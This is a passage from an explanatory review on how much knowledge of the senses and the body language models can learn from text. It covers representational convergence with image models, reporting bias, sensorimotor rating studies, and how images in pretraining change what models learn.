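Because a short caption leaves out most of what a picture shows, the researchers tested whether longer ones would close the gap between language models and image models. They used photographs from ImageNet, a collection in 1,000 categories, and captions of up to 500 words. Longer captions brought the models closer, but the gain stopped at between 100 and 250 words. By CKA, a measure that mostly reflects the few largest differences among items, language and image models reached 83–92% of the agreement between two image models. By RSA, which compares the whole ranking of similarities, they reached only 51–58%. The language models agreed closely with one another about the detail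 within each category, so they had captured that detail but arranged it differently from the image models.

Koepke and colleagues also checked whether better language models were still moving closer to image models, by comparing the newer of 55 language models with the trend that Huh and colleagues had found. The newer models did not continue the trend on benchmarks of reasoning and knowledge, even among models without post-training. The trend partly continued on two benchmarks closer to next-token prediction. Koepke and colleagues varied only the language models, so better image models might still change the result.

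In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026), Gröger, Wen and Brbić showed that similarity scores such as CKA tend to rise with the size of a network even when nothing meaningful is shared. One reason is that the scores count each item's similarity to itself, which is perfect in both models. If a network uses far more numbers to represent each item than there are items, that trivial agreement can dominate the score. Usama and Chang found that pairs of untrained language models with random weights scored 0.864 on CKA, higher than the 0.612 scored by pairs of trained ones.

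Gröger and colleagues corrected for this by estimating the score that unrelated representations would get and counting only the excess. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (Landau and Keren, 2026) reports that many of the alignments then disappeared. The overlap between nearest neighbours remained, and Gröger and colleagues concluded that models converge on local relations but not on a global structure. Koepke and colleagues object to calling these relations local, because in a collection of about 1,000 items the ten nearest neighbours are the nearest 1%, which are alike only in a broad sense. They think the agreement that remained after the correction and the agreement that disappeared both reflect the same broad overlap.

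### Carrying a word from a language model to an image classifier

The studies of convergence so far compare stored patterns. Murphy and Brostow (2026), in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space*, tested whether a pattern from one model has the corresponding effect inside another. They began by finding, for each word, the change to a language model's internal numbers that most increases its tendency to produce that word. At a given layer this is

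v = Jᵀu

where u is the list of numbers against which the model scores the word at its output, and J is a table of how much each number in the last layer changes when each number in the earlier layer changes slightly, averaged over many texts. The result v is a direction, and pushing the internal numbers along it makes the word "elephant", for example, more likely.

Murphy and Brostow found the same kind of direction for each of the 1,000 categories in 19 image classifiers, which had learned without any text to assign photographs to categories identified only by number. Using just under 600 category names, they looked for the rotation that best lined up the language model's directions with the classifier's. A rotation preserves all lengths and angles, so it can't distort one pattern to fit the other. They then tested 120 categories whose names they hadn't used in the fitting. For each, they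 rotated the word's direction from the language model and added it at every position in photographs that the classifier was processing.

A direction from a language model made the classifier favour the named category in all 437 combinations of classifier and language model, multiplying the category's odds against the others by about 20 on average. A direction from a classifier also made a language model more likely to produce the category's name. Most of the language models had learned from text alone.

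The transfer was far from complete. The classifier's own direction for a category multiplied that category's odds by several hundred thousand. On the logarithmic scale that networks use for scores, the borrowed direction had 23% of that effect, and 20% in the reverse direction. Closely related categories also received about two-thirds of the increase. In 47% of tests, the category-specific part of the increase was larger for the intended category than for any related category, compared with 29% by chance.

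The effect was stronger in Qwen3-VL, a model trained on images and text together. Murphy and Brostow showed it two photographs of the same dog side by side and added the rotated difference between "elephant" and "dog" to one half. Across the pairs of objects they tested, the model reported the new object only in that half 92% of the time. The classifiers are a better test of what text and images share without joint training, because Qwen3-VL had already learned to connect pictures with words.

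### How the results fit together

Most of the apparent conflict arises because the studies compared models at different levels of detail. If a collection is spread evenly over 1,000 categories, the nearest 1% of items covers about ten categories. Two models can share many of these neighbours if both group lemons with other fruit. To share the ten nearest items among 15 million, they would also have to weigh a lemon's variety against the angle of the photograph in the same way. Murphy and Brostow compared only whole words and whole categories, so their method could not detect disagreement within a category. Even so, much of the effect they transferred was shared among related categories, as Koepke and colleagues' results would suggest.

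The overlap of neighbours compares everything that shapes a model's similarities, including details that only one of the models represents, while a fitted rotation uses only the part that can be lined up. Fitting the rotation also starts from hundreds of names that the researchers have already matched to categories. Murphy and Brostow's result therefore doesn't show that words and pictures could be connected using a text-only model and an image model without such matches.

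The effect of asking a model to see also fits this account. The cue made the model write a fuller description of the scene, and Koepke and colleagues found that fuller descriptions bring text and image models closer, up to a point. Wang and colleagues' collections each had about 1,000 items, so whether the cue would still help in a collection of millions is an open question.

Comparisons of blind and sighted people show a similar pattern. Both groups classify crows and swans as birds, but they disagree about which animals within a broad group look alike. Although blind people also learn by touch and sound, this suggests that language conveys what kind of thing something is much better than it conveys how members of that kind look.

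Text and image models may broadly agree because both learn the same human way of dividing up the world, which is a simpler explanation than a shared reality. People chose ImageNet's 1,000 categories, took the photographs, and wrote the captions and the text. Murphy and Brostow found that their method failed for image models trained without categories, as this explanation predicts. But those models have no output of their own that corresponds to words, so the method may have failed only because it needs one.

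Landau and Keren argue that no measure of similarity can establish what a model's internal states represent, because a state may match several things equally well if they usually occur together, as dogs and text about dogs do. They recommend studying what the rest of the network does with a state. Murphy and Brostow's transfers are a step in that direction, because they show that a pattern learned from text can serve roughly the right function inside a network that learned only from photographs and category numbers.

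## What text leaves out about the senses and the body

A model can learn a fact about the senses or the body from text only if people would have written something different if the fact had been different.

### Worlds that produce the same text

Suppose that the world might be in state A or state B, and a learner wants to find out from text which it is. By Bayes' rule,

odds of A over B after reading = odds before reading × (probability of the text in A / probability of the text in B)

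If people would write every possible text with the same probability in two possible situations, no amount of reading changes the odds between them. For example, the lemon on someone's kitchen table may or may not have a brown spot underneath. If nobody has looked, everything ever written is equally probable either way, so a reader can't tell whether the spot is there. A person could find out by picking the lemon up.

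It is hard to find general facts about lemons that leave no trace in text. If every lemon weighed a kilogram, recipes would ask for a slice where they now ask for two lemons, and nobody would write about squeezing one in a fist. Even a slight trace can be detected with enough text. Suppose 50% of people who describe lemon skin would call it "waxy" in state A and 51% in state B. With 100 descriptions, the two states are practically impossible to tell apart. With 100,000, we would expect about 50,000 uses of "waxy" in state A and 51,000 in state B. Chance typically shifts the count by only about 160. Halving the difference between the two percentages would quadruple the amount of text needed.

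The absolute limit therefore covers only things that nobody notices, measures or reacts to. The senses can't detect some of these either. If lemons looked to one person the way limes look to another, and both had learned to call lemons "yellow", neither their writing nor a camera would reveal the difference.

A recent theorem sets a limit of a different kind, on how well a reader can recover what a speaker meant. Cheng and Cotterell (2026), in *A Formal Limitation on Learning Human Language From Textual Corpora*, call the intended meaning M, the utterance U and the context C, which includes the physical setting and the earlier conversation. The uncertainty about the meaning that remains once someone has read the utterance splits into two parts:

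H(M | U) = H(M | U, C) + I(M; C | U)

The first part is the uncertainty that remains even for a listener who is present, and the second is the uncertainty that the context would have resolved. For example, Mandarin speakers often drop pronouns, so "have chewing gum?" can mean "do you have chewing gum?" or "does she have chewing gum?". If speakers mean each equally often, someone who reads only the sentence has one bit of uncertainty and can't guess right more than half the time. Everyone at the dinner table knows which is meant, so the first part is zero and the second is the whole bit. Cheng and Cotterell prove that H(M | U) limits how often any system can recover the meaning from the utterance alone, however much text it has learned from. Merrill and colleagues' theorem about programs, by contrast, counted a learner as failing if it made a single error.

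Cheng and Cotterell tested how accurately the intended pronoun can be identified from text alone, using about 905,000 short Chinese television subtitles, a fifth of which dropped a pronoun. They estimated that the highest possible accuracy was about 93%. Copying the pronoun where there was one and guessing "I" elsewhere was right 85% of the time, and classifiers that used the internal representations of six language models did little better. A second test used descriptions, such as "darkish red", that people had given a partner for one of three colour chips. The highest possible accuracy for placing the colour within a set distance of the right one, using only the description, was 70%, and every model scored below that.

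Three of the six models had also learned from images, but this made no difference because they were not shown the scene. A person who read a single subtitle would face the same limit. The theorem applies to what anyone can get from one utterance without its context. This differs from what a model can learn about the world from a large body of text, where the surrounding sentences supply part of the context.

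### The obvious goes unsaid

In practice, missing facts are a smaller problem than facts appearing in text in the wrong proportions. Gordon and Van Durme called this mismatch reporting bias in *Reporting Bias and Knowledge Acquisition* (2013), which used phrase counts from about a trillion words of web text.

| Phrase | Count | Phrase | Count |
|---|---|---|---|
| "murdered" | 2,844,000 | "breathed" | 725,000 |
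| "was late" | 369,000 | "was on time" | 24,000 |
| "won the race" | 66,000 | "lost the race" | 10,000 |
| plane crashes and accidents | 604,000 | motorcycle crashes and accidents | 269,000 |

In 2006, the United States had 83 plane crashes and about 101,000 motorcycle crashes. The web text mentioned heads 400 times as often as spleens, although nearly everyone is born with both.

The philosopher Paul Grice argued that speakers give as much information as the listener needs and no more. People therefore mention that a pencil is blue but rarely that it is yellow, and that a man has one leg but not that he has two. Gordon and Van Durme add that people also write about what interests them. A reporter covering a forest fire gives the number of houses destroyed but doesn't mention the chipmunks. These omissions distort the picture of the world in text, and the distortion varies by genre, for example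 between a sports page and an encyclopedia.

Text may still contain evidence of facts that people leave unstated. Gordon and Van Durme list several kinds of sentence that provide it. "Both my legs hurt" presupposes that people have two legs. "I hadn't slept in days" implies that people usually sleep every day, and "The tree had no branches" implies that trees usually have them. "I dropped the glass, but it didn't break" shows that the writer expected it to break.

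Gordon and Van Durme wrote about programs that collect facts by counting statements in text. Such programs miss most of these clues, but next-token prediction rewards a model for using them. The words "but it didn't break" are much more likely after "I dropped the glass" than after "I dropped the sponge", and a model can lower its loss by learning this difference. People would add those words less often if glasses bounced. Reporting bias therefore misleads a learner that treats the frequency of a statement as the frequency of the fact much more than one that can work out why people wrote the statement.

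### Green bananas

Bananas are the standard example of reporting bias. In Google's collection of digitised books, "green banana" is more than four times as common as "yellow banana". If 90% of the bananas people write about are yellow and 10% are green, and writers mention the colour of 1% of the yellow ones and 39% of the green ones, then a thousand mentions of bananas will include 9 of "yellow banana" and 39 of "green banana". But the same counts would arise if half the bananas were yellow and half green, and writers mentioned the colour of 1.8% of the yellow ones and 7.8% of the green ones. The two counts alone therefore don't determine what share of the bananas are yellow. Other sentences can distinguish the two cases, such as "the bananas were still green" or a description of a raincoat as banana yellow.

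Writers often leave out an object's typical colour, and in 2021 language models didn't seem to work it out from other sentences. For *The World of an Octopus*, Paik, Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues (2021) asked people online how often each of 521 objects has each of 11 colours. They divided the objects into those with one typical colour, such as carrots, those with a few, such as apples, and those that could be any colour, such as cars. In digitised books, writers put a colour word before the name of a one-colour object 5.6% of the time, compared with 20.3% for objects of any colour. For one-colour objects, the colour mentioned most often in the books was the true typical colour only 44% of the time. RoBERTa, the best of the text-only models, got 43%, even though Paik and colleagues tried several wordings and kept the best result for each object. The models' predictions were also closer to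 the skewed colour frequencies in text than to people's judgements.

A year later, Liu, Eisenschlos and colleagues (2022), in *Do ever larger octopi still amplify reporting biases?*, repeated the test with larger text-only models. They gave each model five worked examples and asked for the colour of most carrots, bananas and so on. These are the results for one-colour objects. The sizes of the GPT-3 models are outside estimates, since OpenAI did not publish them.

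| Source of the answer | Correct |
|---|---|
| Most frequent colour in books | 44% |
| GPT-3, about 350 million weights | 20% |
| GPT-3, about 1.3 billion | 32% |
| GPT-3, about 6.7 billion | 54% |
| GPT-3, about 175 billion | 82% |
| PaLM (Google), 540 billion | 81% |

Liu and colleagues looked at ten of PaLM's errors and found only one clear mistake, the answer that picnic baskets are red. The others came from ambiguous questions or from how the data had been collected. As the GPT-3 models grew, their answers at first became more similar to the counts in books. That similarity levelled off at the largest size, while agreement with people's judgements kept rising.

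The result shows that this bias was a limit of small models rather than of text-only learning, but it doesn't show how the larger models overcame it. Liu and colleagues point out that a large model might have memorised longer passages that state an object's usual colour, or might have learned that "most" refers to the typical case. Either would be learning from text, but memorisation would not help with a fact that nobody states.

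Colour is also a fairly easy property to learn from words, because it combines with objects in a regular way. Black shoes are roughly the same colour as a black horse, whereas "before a game" and "before an exam" describe scenes with little in common. Kamath, Hessel and colleagues (2026) make this comparison in *Scale Can't Overcome Pragmatics*, where they also found reporting bias in image captions. A person captioning a photograph writes "a cat and a dog", not "a cat to the left of a dog". In a collection of about two billion captioned web images, they estimate that 0.1% of captions describe a spatial relation visible in the picture, while the word "black" alone appears in 3.2%. Adding more captions of the same kind doesn't change these proportions, because people's captioning habits stay the same.

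### Ratings for each sense and body part

Psychologists have measured a much wider range of perception than colour by asking people to rate words, and they publish the average ratings in tables called sensorimotor norms. The largest, the Lancaster norms, contain ratings by 3,500 people of about 40,000 English words. Participants rated, from 0 to 5, how much they experience each word's meaning through sight, hearing, touch, taste, smell and sensations inside the body. They did the same for actions of the hand and arm, foot and leg, mouth and throat, head, and torso.

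Xu, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features*, gave the same task to GPT-3.5, GPT-4, and Google's PaLM 2 and Gemini 1.0 Pro. The 4,442 words they analysed had also been rated, in another set of norms, on seven other dimensions: how pleasant, exciting, concrete, large, masculine or feminine, and easy to imagine the word's meaning is, and how much control it makes people feel. Xu and colleagues call these dimensions non-sensorimotor because they aren't about a particular sense or body part.

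For each dimension, the researchers calculated how well each person's ratings correlated with every other person's, and how well the ratings from each run of a model correlated with each person's. They then counted the cases in which they found no evidence that the model resembled people less than people resembled each other.

| Model | Non-sensorimotor (7 dimensions) | Senses (6) | Body parts (5) |
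|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 7 | 4 | 2 |
| GPT-3.5 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Gemini | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| PaLM | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| All four | 16 of 28 | 4 of 24 | 2 of 20 |

GPT-4 was the only model to reach the human standard on any sense or body part. Its ratings for touch, sight and the hand agreed with individual people's ratings more closely than those people agreed with one another. This standard is easier to meet than it sounds. If two people's ratings correlate at 0.5, each person's ratings correlate at about 0.7 with the average of a large group, because averaging cancels out individual differences. A model that gives typical ratings can therefore be somewhat inaccurate and still match people as well as they match each other. This makes GPT-4's successes less impressive and the other three models' failures more striking.

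Xu and colleagues also used representational similarity analysis to compare how models and people arranged the words overall. OpenAI's models agreed with people least about the body parts, while Google's did about equally badly on the senses and the body. The difference between kinds of dimension remained after the researchers controlled for how concrete each word was.

Xu and colleagues then tested whether images explained GPT-4's lead. They measured how visual each of the 18 dimensions is by correlating people's ratings on it with their ratings for sight. Ease of imagining is very visual (0.69) and taste is not (0.01). GPT-4 had improved most over GPT-3.5 on the more visual dimensions. The strength of a dimension's correlation with sight accounted for 70% of the variation in GPT-4's gains (R² = 0.70) and 26% in Gemini's gains over PaLM.

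This is suggestive, but it doesn't isolate the effect of images. GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 also differ in their training text and post-training, and OpenAI has not published the details. Researchers disagree on whether GPT-4 was trained on images at all, since Hauptman and colleagues described their version as trained only on text. There are also only 18 dimensions, and people may write most about the visual ones because vision is such a large part of everyday life. A model that learned more from text alone would then probably improve most on the same dimensions.

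Another result from the same study counts against images as the explanation. Xu and colleagues report that DeepSeek-V3, a text model, performed about as well as GPT-4, so images don't seem necessary to reach that level. They cite the result for a different purpose, to show that their overall pattern holds in a newer model, with good agreement on the non-sensorimotor dimensions and continued difficulty with the finer sensory and motor ones.

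The four main models date from 2023, so their scores are a poor guide to how well models from late 2026 would do. The order of difficulty is more likely to hold for newer models. Xu and colleagues suggest that models did worst on the body either because people rarely describe movements or because knowing about movements depends on making them.

### The ratings hidden in word embeddings

GPT-3.5's poor ratings don't prove that text lacks the information, because a model may have learned something from text that it doesn't use when asked for a number from 0 to 5.

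Chen, Parti and colleagues (2026), in *Chinese sensorimotor and embodiment norms for 3,000 lexicalized concepts*, looked for the information directly in embeddings built from Chinese web pages and news. They had 378 Mandarin speakers rate 3,000 words on the same 11 senses and body parts as the Lancaster norms, and 2,859 of these words had embeddings. They fitted a weighted sum of each embedding's numbers to the ratings of nine-tenths of the words, used it to predict the ratings of the rest, and repeated this until every word had a prediction.

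The predictions correlated with people's ratings at 0.62 on average, ranging from 0.39 for taste to 0.78 for sight. People rated "breakfast" 4.5 out of 5 for taste, and the prediction was 3.0. They rated "longing" 4.2 for internal sensation, and the prediction was 3.6. The network that produced the embeddings had never processed an image or answered a question.

Gupta, Mintz and Thomason (2026), in *Words that make SENSE*, did the same for 34,110 English words and phrases from the Lancaster norms. With ratings rescaled to run from 0 to 1, predicting the average rating for every word gave a mean squared error of 0.028. A small neural network using embeddings reduced this to 0.016 or 0.017, whether the embeddings came from BERT or from older programs such as word2vec.

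The two studies seem to disagree about taste and smell because so few words have either. In English, Gupta and colleagues had their smallest errors on these senses, while in Chinese the correlations were the lowest. More than 80% of the Chinese words scored below 1 for each sense. A program that predicts almost no taste for "theory", "Tuesday" and "bridge" will make tiny errors, but it can't put them in the right order, because the differences between their ratings are mostly noise. Neither result is much evidence of how well text captures the taste of food.

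Both studies needed people's ratings to extract the information. Their results show that words with similar sensory profiles have systematically related embeddings, so once people have rated a few thousand words, a simple formula can predict the ratings of the rest. Without those ratings, the embeddings don't show which direction in the numbers corresponds to smell, just as the octopus that came ashore needed help with colours.

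Another way of providing ratings is to train the model on them. Wu, Conde and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Fine-Tuning Improve Sensorimotor Representations in Large Language Models?*, did this with GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model that also accepts images. Before fine-tuning, the similarities between English words in the model's ratings had an overall correlation of only 0.19 with those in people's ratings. Its ratings for sight correlated with people's at −0.08, so experience with images had not given it good visual ratings. Fine-tuning on English ratings raised the overall correlation to 0.72. Fine-tuning on Dutch ratings raised it to 0.58, which suggests that the model had learned more than the ratings of particular English words. The Dutch ratings covered only the senses, yet training on them also improved the model's ratings for the body parts.

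The training gave the model no new contact with the world, so the improvement must come from the ratings and from what the model had already learned. The improvement also depended on the form of the task. When Wu and colleagues fine-tuned another copy on questions and answers about sensory properties, its ratings barely improved. If the training had improved how the model represents smells, its performance would probably have improved in both tasks. Fine-tuning more likely taught the model how people use the rating scale and which of its existing information to draw on.

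### Talk about sensation

All these studies compare a model's statements with people's, so a critic could object that they test how people talk about sensation and not sensation itself. A person who has never been able to smell could learn that others rate "coffee" highly for smell, and so could a model.

When Xu and colleagues used the original instructions, the models replied that they had no body and could not experience words by sensing or moving. The researchers therefore asked to what extent "human beings" experience each word. The people in the norms had reported on their own experience, while the models were predicting other people's reports. A perfect score would show that a model predicts these reports well, but not that it has any sensations, and a poor score would not show that it has none.

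The ratings are also a coarse measure of perceptual knowledge, because they record how strongly people experience something through a sense but not what the experience is like. Lemon and chocolate could both get 5 out of 5 for taste, so a model could reproduce all 11 numbers for every word in English and still have no information about which of the two is sour. A model might also describe the taste of a lemon accurately but rate it inaccurately, because it uses the scale differently from people.

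The ratings do reflect something about how people process words, though. Chen and colleagues found that Mandarin speakers recognise words with strong sensory or bodily associations slightly faster and more accurately, even after allowing for word length and frequency. The best combined score explained only about one percentage point more of the variation in speed and two points more of the variation in errors. A model's ratings would play the same role only if they reflected something that affects how the model processes words in general, and collecting ratings alone can't show whether they do.

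### What models mention unprompted

One way round this problem is to ask for something other than a rating. A person asked what the word "art" brings to mind might mention a painting, a feeling of awe or a favourite concert. Chlapanis, Menis Mastromichalakis and Papadimitriou (2026), in *The Grounding Gap*, gave tasks of this kind, using only abstract words, to 21 language models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. In the first experiment, each model listed four properties for each of 293 nouns, following the same instructions as people in an earlier study. Another model then sorted the answers into sensory and motor experience, emotion and other internal states, social matters, and associations between words.

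For each of the four categories, the researchers checked whether the nouns that drew many answers of that kind from people also drew many from the model. The correlation, averaged over the categories, was at most 0.38 for any model, whereas two groups of people would have correlated at about 0.97. The models listed more word associations and fewer emotions than people did, and they resembled one another more than they resembled people. Larger models did no better. A second experiment with different words and categories gave almost the same result, 0.37 against 0.92.

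The same models did far better when Chlapanis and colleagues asked them to rate 751 nouns on 14 dimensions such as colour, touch, movement and emotion. The best model scored 0.76, compared with an estimated 0.87 for people, and larger models did better on this task. On the 93 words that appeared in both tasks, the models reached 78% of the human figure for rating and 32% for listing.

Sorting answers into categories is an obvious weak point, since two of the researchers agreed on only 69% of the answers they sorted by hand. But replacing the model's labels with theirs changed the average correlation by just 0.014, far too little to explain the gap. Changing the instructions or the number of properties didn't close the gap either.

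The gap is harder to interpret. Chlapanis and colleagues think models can recognise the dimensions on which people ground abstract words but don't draw on them as people do when answering freely. They found some support for this inside two smaller models from Google's Gemma 3 family. They used a tool that breaks a network's internal numbers into separate features, and found some features that followed people's ratings, sometimes more closely than the model's own ratings did. Increasing the activity of a feature linked to social life raised the share of social properties in the model's lists by 14.7 percentage points.

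Free lists may also reflect the style a model learned in post-training. An assistant trained to sound neutral and informative may answer a question about "justice" as a dictionary would. Chlapanis and colleagues found that models without post-training were moderately closer to people, although they showed the same overall pattern.

Hicke, Hamilton and Mimno (2025), in *The Zero Body Problem*, compared stories that people and 19 models wrote from the same 1,000 prompts, scoring the words with the Lancaster norms and a measure of concreteness. Every model differed from the human writers on at least 10 of the 12 scales, though the differences were small on average. Google's Gemini models used more sensory language than people on most scales, while most of the models from Meta, Microsoft, Alibaba and the Allen Institute for AI used less. If the lack of a body caused these differences, all the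 models should have differed from people in a similar way.

Hicke and colleagues also checked a public set of human preferences that Anthropic had collected for post-training. The answers people rejected contained more visual and concrete language than the ones they chose, so training on these preferences could teach a model to avoid such language. This wouldn't explain the shortage of emotion in Chlapanis and colleagues' lists, since the chosen answers contained slightly more words for inner feelings than the rejected ones.

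### How things behave and how to handle them

Ratings and lists of properties cover little of physical common sense, the everyday understanding of how objects behave and what people can do with them. Gordon and Van Durme thought that much of this never gets into text because people learn it before they learn to speak, or don't need to learn it. Their examples include knowing that solid objects keep their shape, that nobody can grab something out of reach, and that people can't walk through walls.

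People rarely state these facts, but their sentences often depend on them. "She stood on a chair to reach the lemons" makes sense only if standing higher extends a person's reach. "The cook threw the waiter a lemon" implies that a lemon is light enough to throw, and many such sentences together put objects in a rough order of size and weight. Shops and recipes add exact weights in grams. A model might combine facts like these to work out an answer that no text contains. Asked whether a lemon would hold a heavy door open, it could reason that lemons are light, round and soft, so the lemon would probably roll away or get crushed.

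Questions in words can test only the physical knowledge that words can express, and words express most manual skill badly. Someone squeezing a wet lemon tightens their grip as it starts to slip, usually without noticing, and couldn't report by how much. Cookery books would read the same if people needed a slightly stronger grip. Engineers and physiologists do measure grip, and a model can learn their published figures. But the average force on a dry cylinder doesn't determine how to adjust the fingers from moment to moment on a particular lemon. Those adjustments require feedback from the lemon while the system is holding it.

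## What changes when images and video join the pretraining data

Images and video can teach a model things that text leaves out. A photograph of a lemon, for example, shows the dimples in its skin and perhaps a brown spot that nobody has written about. What a model learns from images and video depends on the training objective, because the objective determines which parts of a picture matter and whether the model connects them to words.

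### Pictures as extra tokens

One approach is to turn images into tokens and train the model to predict them along with the words. VideoBERT, which Google researchers introduced in 2019, is an early example. Yun, Sun and Pavlick (2021) describe how it works in *Does Vision-and-Language Pretraining Improve Lexical Grounding?* VideoBERT's developers cut about 300,000 YouTube cooking videos into 1.5-second segments and used a program to sort similar segments into clusters, each of which served as a "visual word". The model received the cook's transcribed speech with the visual words for the same part of the video, and filled in blanks in both. If segments showing a hand squeezing often accompany "now squeeze the lemon", the model can lower its loss by connecting "squeeze" to such segments.

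Later models divide still images into smaller pieces. Chameleon, a 2024 model from Meta, represents an image as 1,024 tokens from a vocabulary of 8,192 and predicts them with the same cross-entropy loss as words. A random guess among 8,192 tokens has a loss of 13 bits, so one image can add up to 13,000 bits to the total, while a ten-word caption might add 50. Most of what the model learns is therefore how images continue, such as where the next dimple in a surface falls, rather than which words go with them.

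Many multimodal models take pictures as input and predict only the text around them, so a picture affects training only when it helps predict a word. The model learns that "yellow" is likely after a picture of a lemon, but training doesn't reward it for representing a brown spot on the lemon unless nearby text mentions the spot.

### Matching pictures with captions

OpenAI's CLIP doesn't predict tokens at all. It has one network for pictures and one for captions, each of which produces a list of numbers. Training takes a large batch of captioned pictures and rewards the networks when each picture's list is more similar to that of its own caption than to those of the other captions. If s(i, j) is the scaled similarity between picture i and caption j, the loss for picture i is

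−log [ exp s(i, i) / Σⱼ exp s(i, j) ]

The sum runs over all the captions in the batch. A second term compares each caption with all the pictures in the same way. Researchers call this a contrastive objective.

Suppose a photograph of a lemon has a similarity of 5 to its own caption, 4 to a caption about a lime and 0 to one about a hammer. The formula gives the right caption a probability of 73%, a loss of 0.46 bits. Replacing the lime caption with one about a spanner, also with a similarity of 0, raises the probability to 99% and cuts the loss to 0.02 bits. The model therefore learns to distinguish lemons from limes almost entirely from batches that contain both. CLIP's training batches held 32,768 pairs, so they would often have included both fruits. But they would rarely have included both "a lemon to the left of a lime" and "a lime to the left of a lemon", so the objective does little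 to train a model to tell those captions apart.

CLIP connects the word "lemon" to whatever distinguishes pictures whose captions mention lemons. This links the word to how lemons look much more directly than a text-only model can, but the captions contain only what people chose to mention. Someone who posts a photograph of a kitchen table with the caption "Lemonade season!" leaves out the colour of the lemons, the number of glasses and the window behind them. Xie and Alanwar compare this to a parlour game in which one player describes a picture and another draws it without seeing it. The drawing is usually good enough for a third player to guess the subject, but it never matches the original. Kamath and colleagues found that captions seldom describe where things are, and this reporting bias therefore also limits what a model learns from the pictures themselves.

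### Predicting what is hidden

The computer scientist Yann LeCun thinks that predicting every detail of a picture is a mistake. Gamble's *AI for the Real World* reports LeCun's example of a pen balanced on someone's hand. When the person lets go, anyone can predict that the pen will fall, but nobody can predict in which direction. A model that has to predict the next frame pixel by pixel is penalised for failing to predict the direction, even if it correctly predicts that the pen will fall.

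In *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026), a published conversation, LeCun proposes predicting an abstract representation of the missing part instead. He calls the design a joint-embedding predictive architecture, or JEPA. V-JEPA, the version for video, hides part of a clip. One network, the encoder, turns the visible part into lists of numbers. A second network uses these to predict the lists that an encoder would produce for the hidden part:

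loss = distance between P(E(visible)) and E′(hidden)

Here E is the encoder, P the predictor, and E′ the encoder that provides the targets. If the direction of the fall is unpredictable, the encoder can lower the loss by representing only the fact that the pen has fallen. However, it could also reach zero loss by producing the same numbers for every video, a failure LeCun calls collapse. V-JEPA counters this by making E′ a slowly updated copy of E, and by not letting training adjust E′ directly to make its output easier to predict.

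LeCun also says that nobody knows how to give a useful probability to every possible video frame. Models that predict image tokens one at a time do assign such probabilities, so his stronger objection is that they use most of their capacity on irrelevant detail. *Beyond Language Modeling* (Tong, Fan and colleagues, 2026), which LeCun co-wrote, provides some evidence for this. In the study, models trained on text and pictures together learned to restore pictures from noise. Those that restored the output of an encoder trained to capture a picture's content generated better pictures than those that restored raw pixels, but the models trained on pixels were only slightly worse at answering questions about pictures.

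V-JEPA is trained without words, so someone has to connect words to what it has learned afterwards. Fang (2026), in *Write-Protected Discrete Bottlenecks for Language-Grounded World Models*, tested which kind of training makes this easier for words about position. Fang passed views of a simulated grid of 25 squares containing six coloured objects through a trained network, reduced each output to one of 64 symbols, and trained a small program to name the position from the symbol.

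| Network | Trained on | Positions named correctly |
|---|---|---|
| V-JEPA | Video without words | 28.1% |
| Small network | Exploring the same grid | 26.1% |
| CLIP | Pictures with captions | 23.1% |
| Small network | Nothing | 12.5% |

Fang concludes that physical interaction prepares a network for such words better than language does. The evidence is weak, since each figure averages only three runs. V-JEPA and CLIP also differ in data and size as well as objective, and V-JEPA learned from video, not from physical interaction. The result is still consistent with the idea that captions teach a model little about position.

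### Twins with and without pictures

All these methods connect words and pictures in some way, but that doesn't necessarily make a model better at language. A fair test would compare two models that differ only in whether their training data included pictures. Xu and colleagues compared GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which differ in other ways too.

Yun and colleagues compared VideoBERT, trained on cooking videos, and VisualBERT, trained on photographs with five captions each, with versions trained on the same speech or captions without the pictures. In one text-only test, the models chose the better of two ways to achieve a physical goal, such as using steel wool or a cotton ball to remove the gloss from furniture. Guessing would give 50%. After light fine-tuning, VideoBERT got 63.7% right and its text-only version 62.4%, while VisualBERT got 61.7% and its text-only version 58.6%. On tests of sentence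 meaning, such as working out who did what to whom, the typical difference between models trained with and without pictures was about half a percentage point. The models trained with pictures were also no better at separating uses of "knife" that described a sharp knife from those that described a dull one. Yun and colleagues point out that cooking videos and captions cover a narrow range of material, and that training on broader material might do more.

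In 2024 Chengxu Zhuang, Evelina Fedorenko and Jacob Andreas studied how the benefit of pictures depends on the amount of text. They trained several kinds of language model with and without pictures, on datasets of different sizes, and measured how well the models learned word similarity, relations between words and the properties of words. Pictures helped almost only when there was little text, and the benefit sometimes vanished when the models could also make full use of which words occur together. Models that relied mainly on pictures learned noticeably different relations between words than models that relied mainly on text.

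In the same year, Wai Keen Vong and colleagues studied a more natural small dataset: 61 hours of video from a camera that one child wore on his head at times between the ages of 6 and 25 months, covering about 1% of his waking life. They trained a contrastive model, similar to CLIP, on 600,000 frames and 37,500 transcribed utterances from the people around him. Given a word and four pictures, the model chose the right picture 62% of the time, compared with 25% by chance. When the researchers shuffled the utterances so that they no longer matched the frames, accuracy fell almost to chance. The original model was right 35% of the time on pictures of unfamiliar examples of the same kinds of object.

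The study shows that a general learning method can connect words like "ball" to objects using a tiny part of one child's experience, but not that children learn this way. The model received written transcripts, so it didn't have to pick words out of a stream of sound. Parents also often talk about what a child is looking at, so their choices helped match words to images in the data.

### Larger twins

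Current models learn from far more text, so Zhuang and colleagues' evidence suggests that pictures should add less. In *Scaling Native Multimodal Pre-Training From Scratch*, Wu, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained models at the Chinese company Tencent on 250 billion tokens of text plus up to 75 billion tokens of illustrated documents. The extra data made little difference to the average score on 16 language tests. But the models trained on it did better on text-only questions about mazes and maps, and the gap widened as the models grew.

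Those models had seen more words as well as pictures. In *More Than Seeing*, the same group (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) removed this difference by training six pairs of models that used 71 million to 3 billion weights per token. Both models in a pair saw the same documents in the same order, but one had every piece of every picture replaced by a blank token. That model was worse at predicting the words next to pictures, and the gap between the two grew from about 3% to 8% of the loss as training compute increased. On ordinary text, their losses never differed by more than about 0.13%, and their scores on 15 general language tests were nearly the same.

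The researchers then gave the models 15 spatial reasoning tests written entirely in words. The table shows the results for the largest pair. In Blocksworld, the model has to list the moves that turn one arrangement of stacked blocks into another.

| Text-only test | Trained with blanks | Trained with pictures |
|---|---|---|
| All spatial tests, average | 39.9% | 44.3% |
| Blocksworld | 21.0% | 27.6% |
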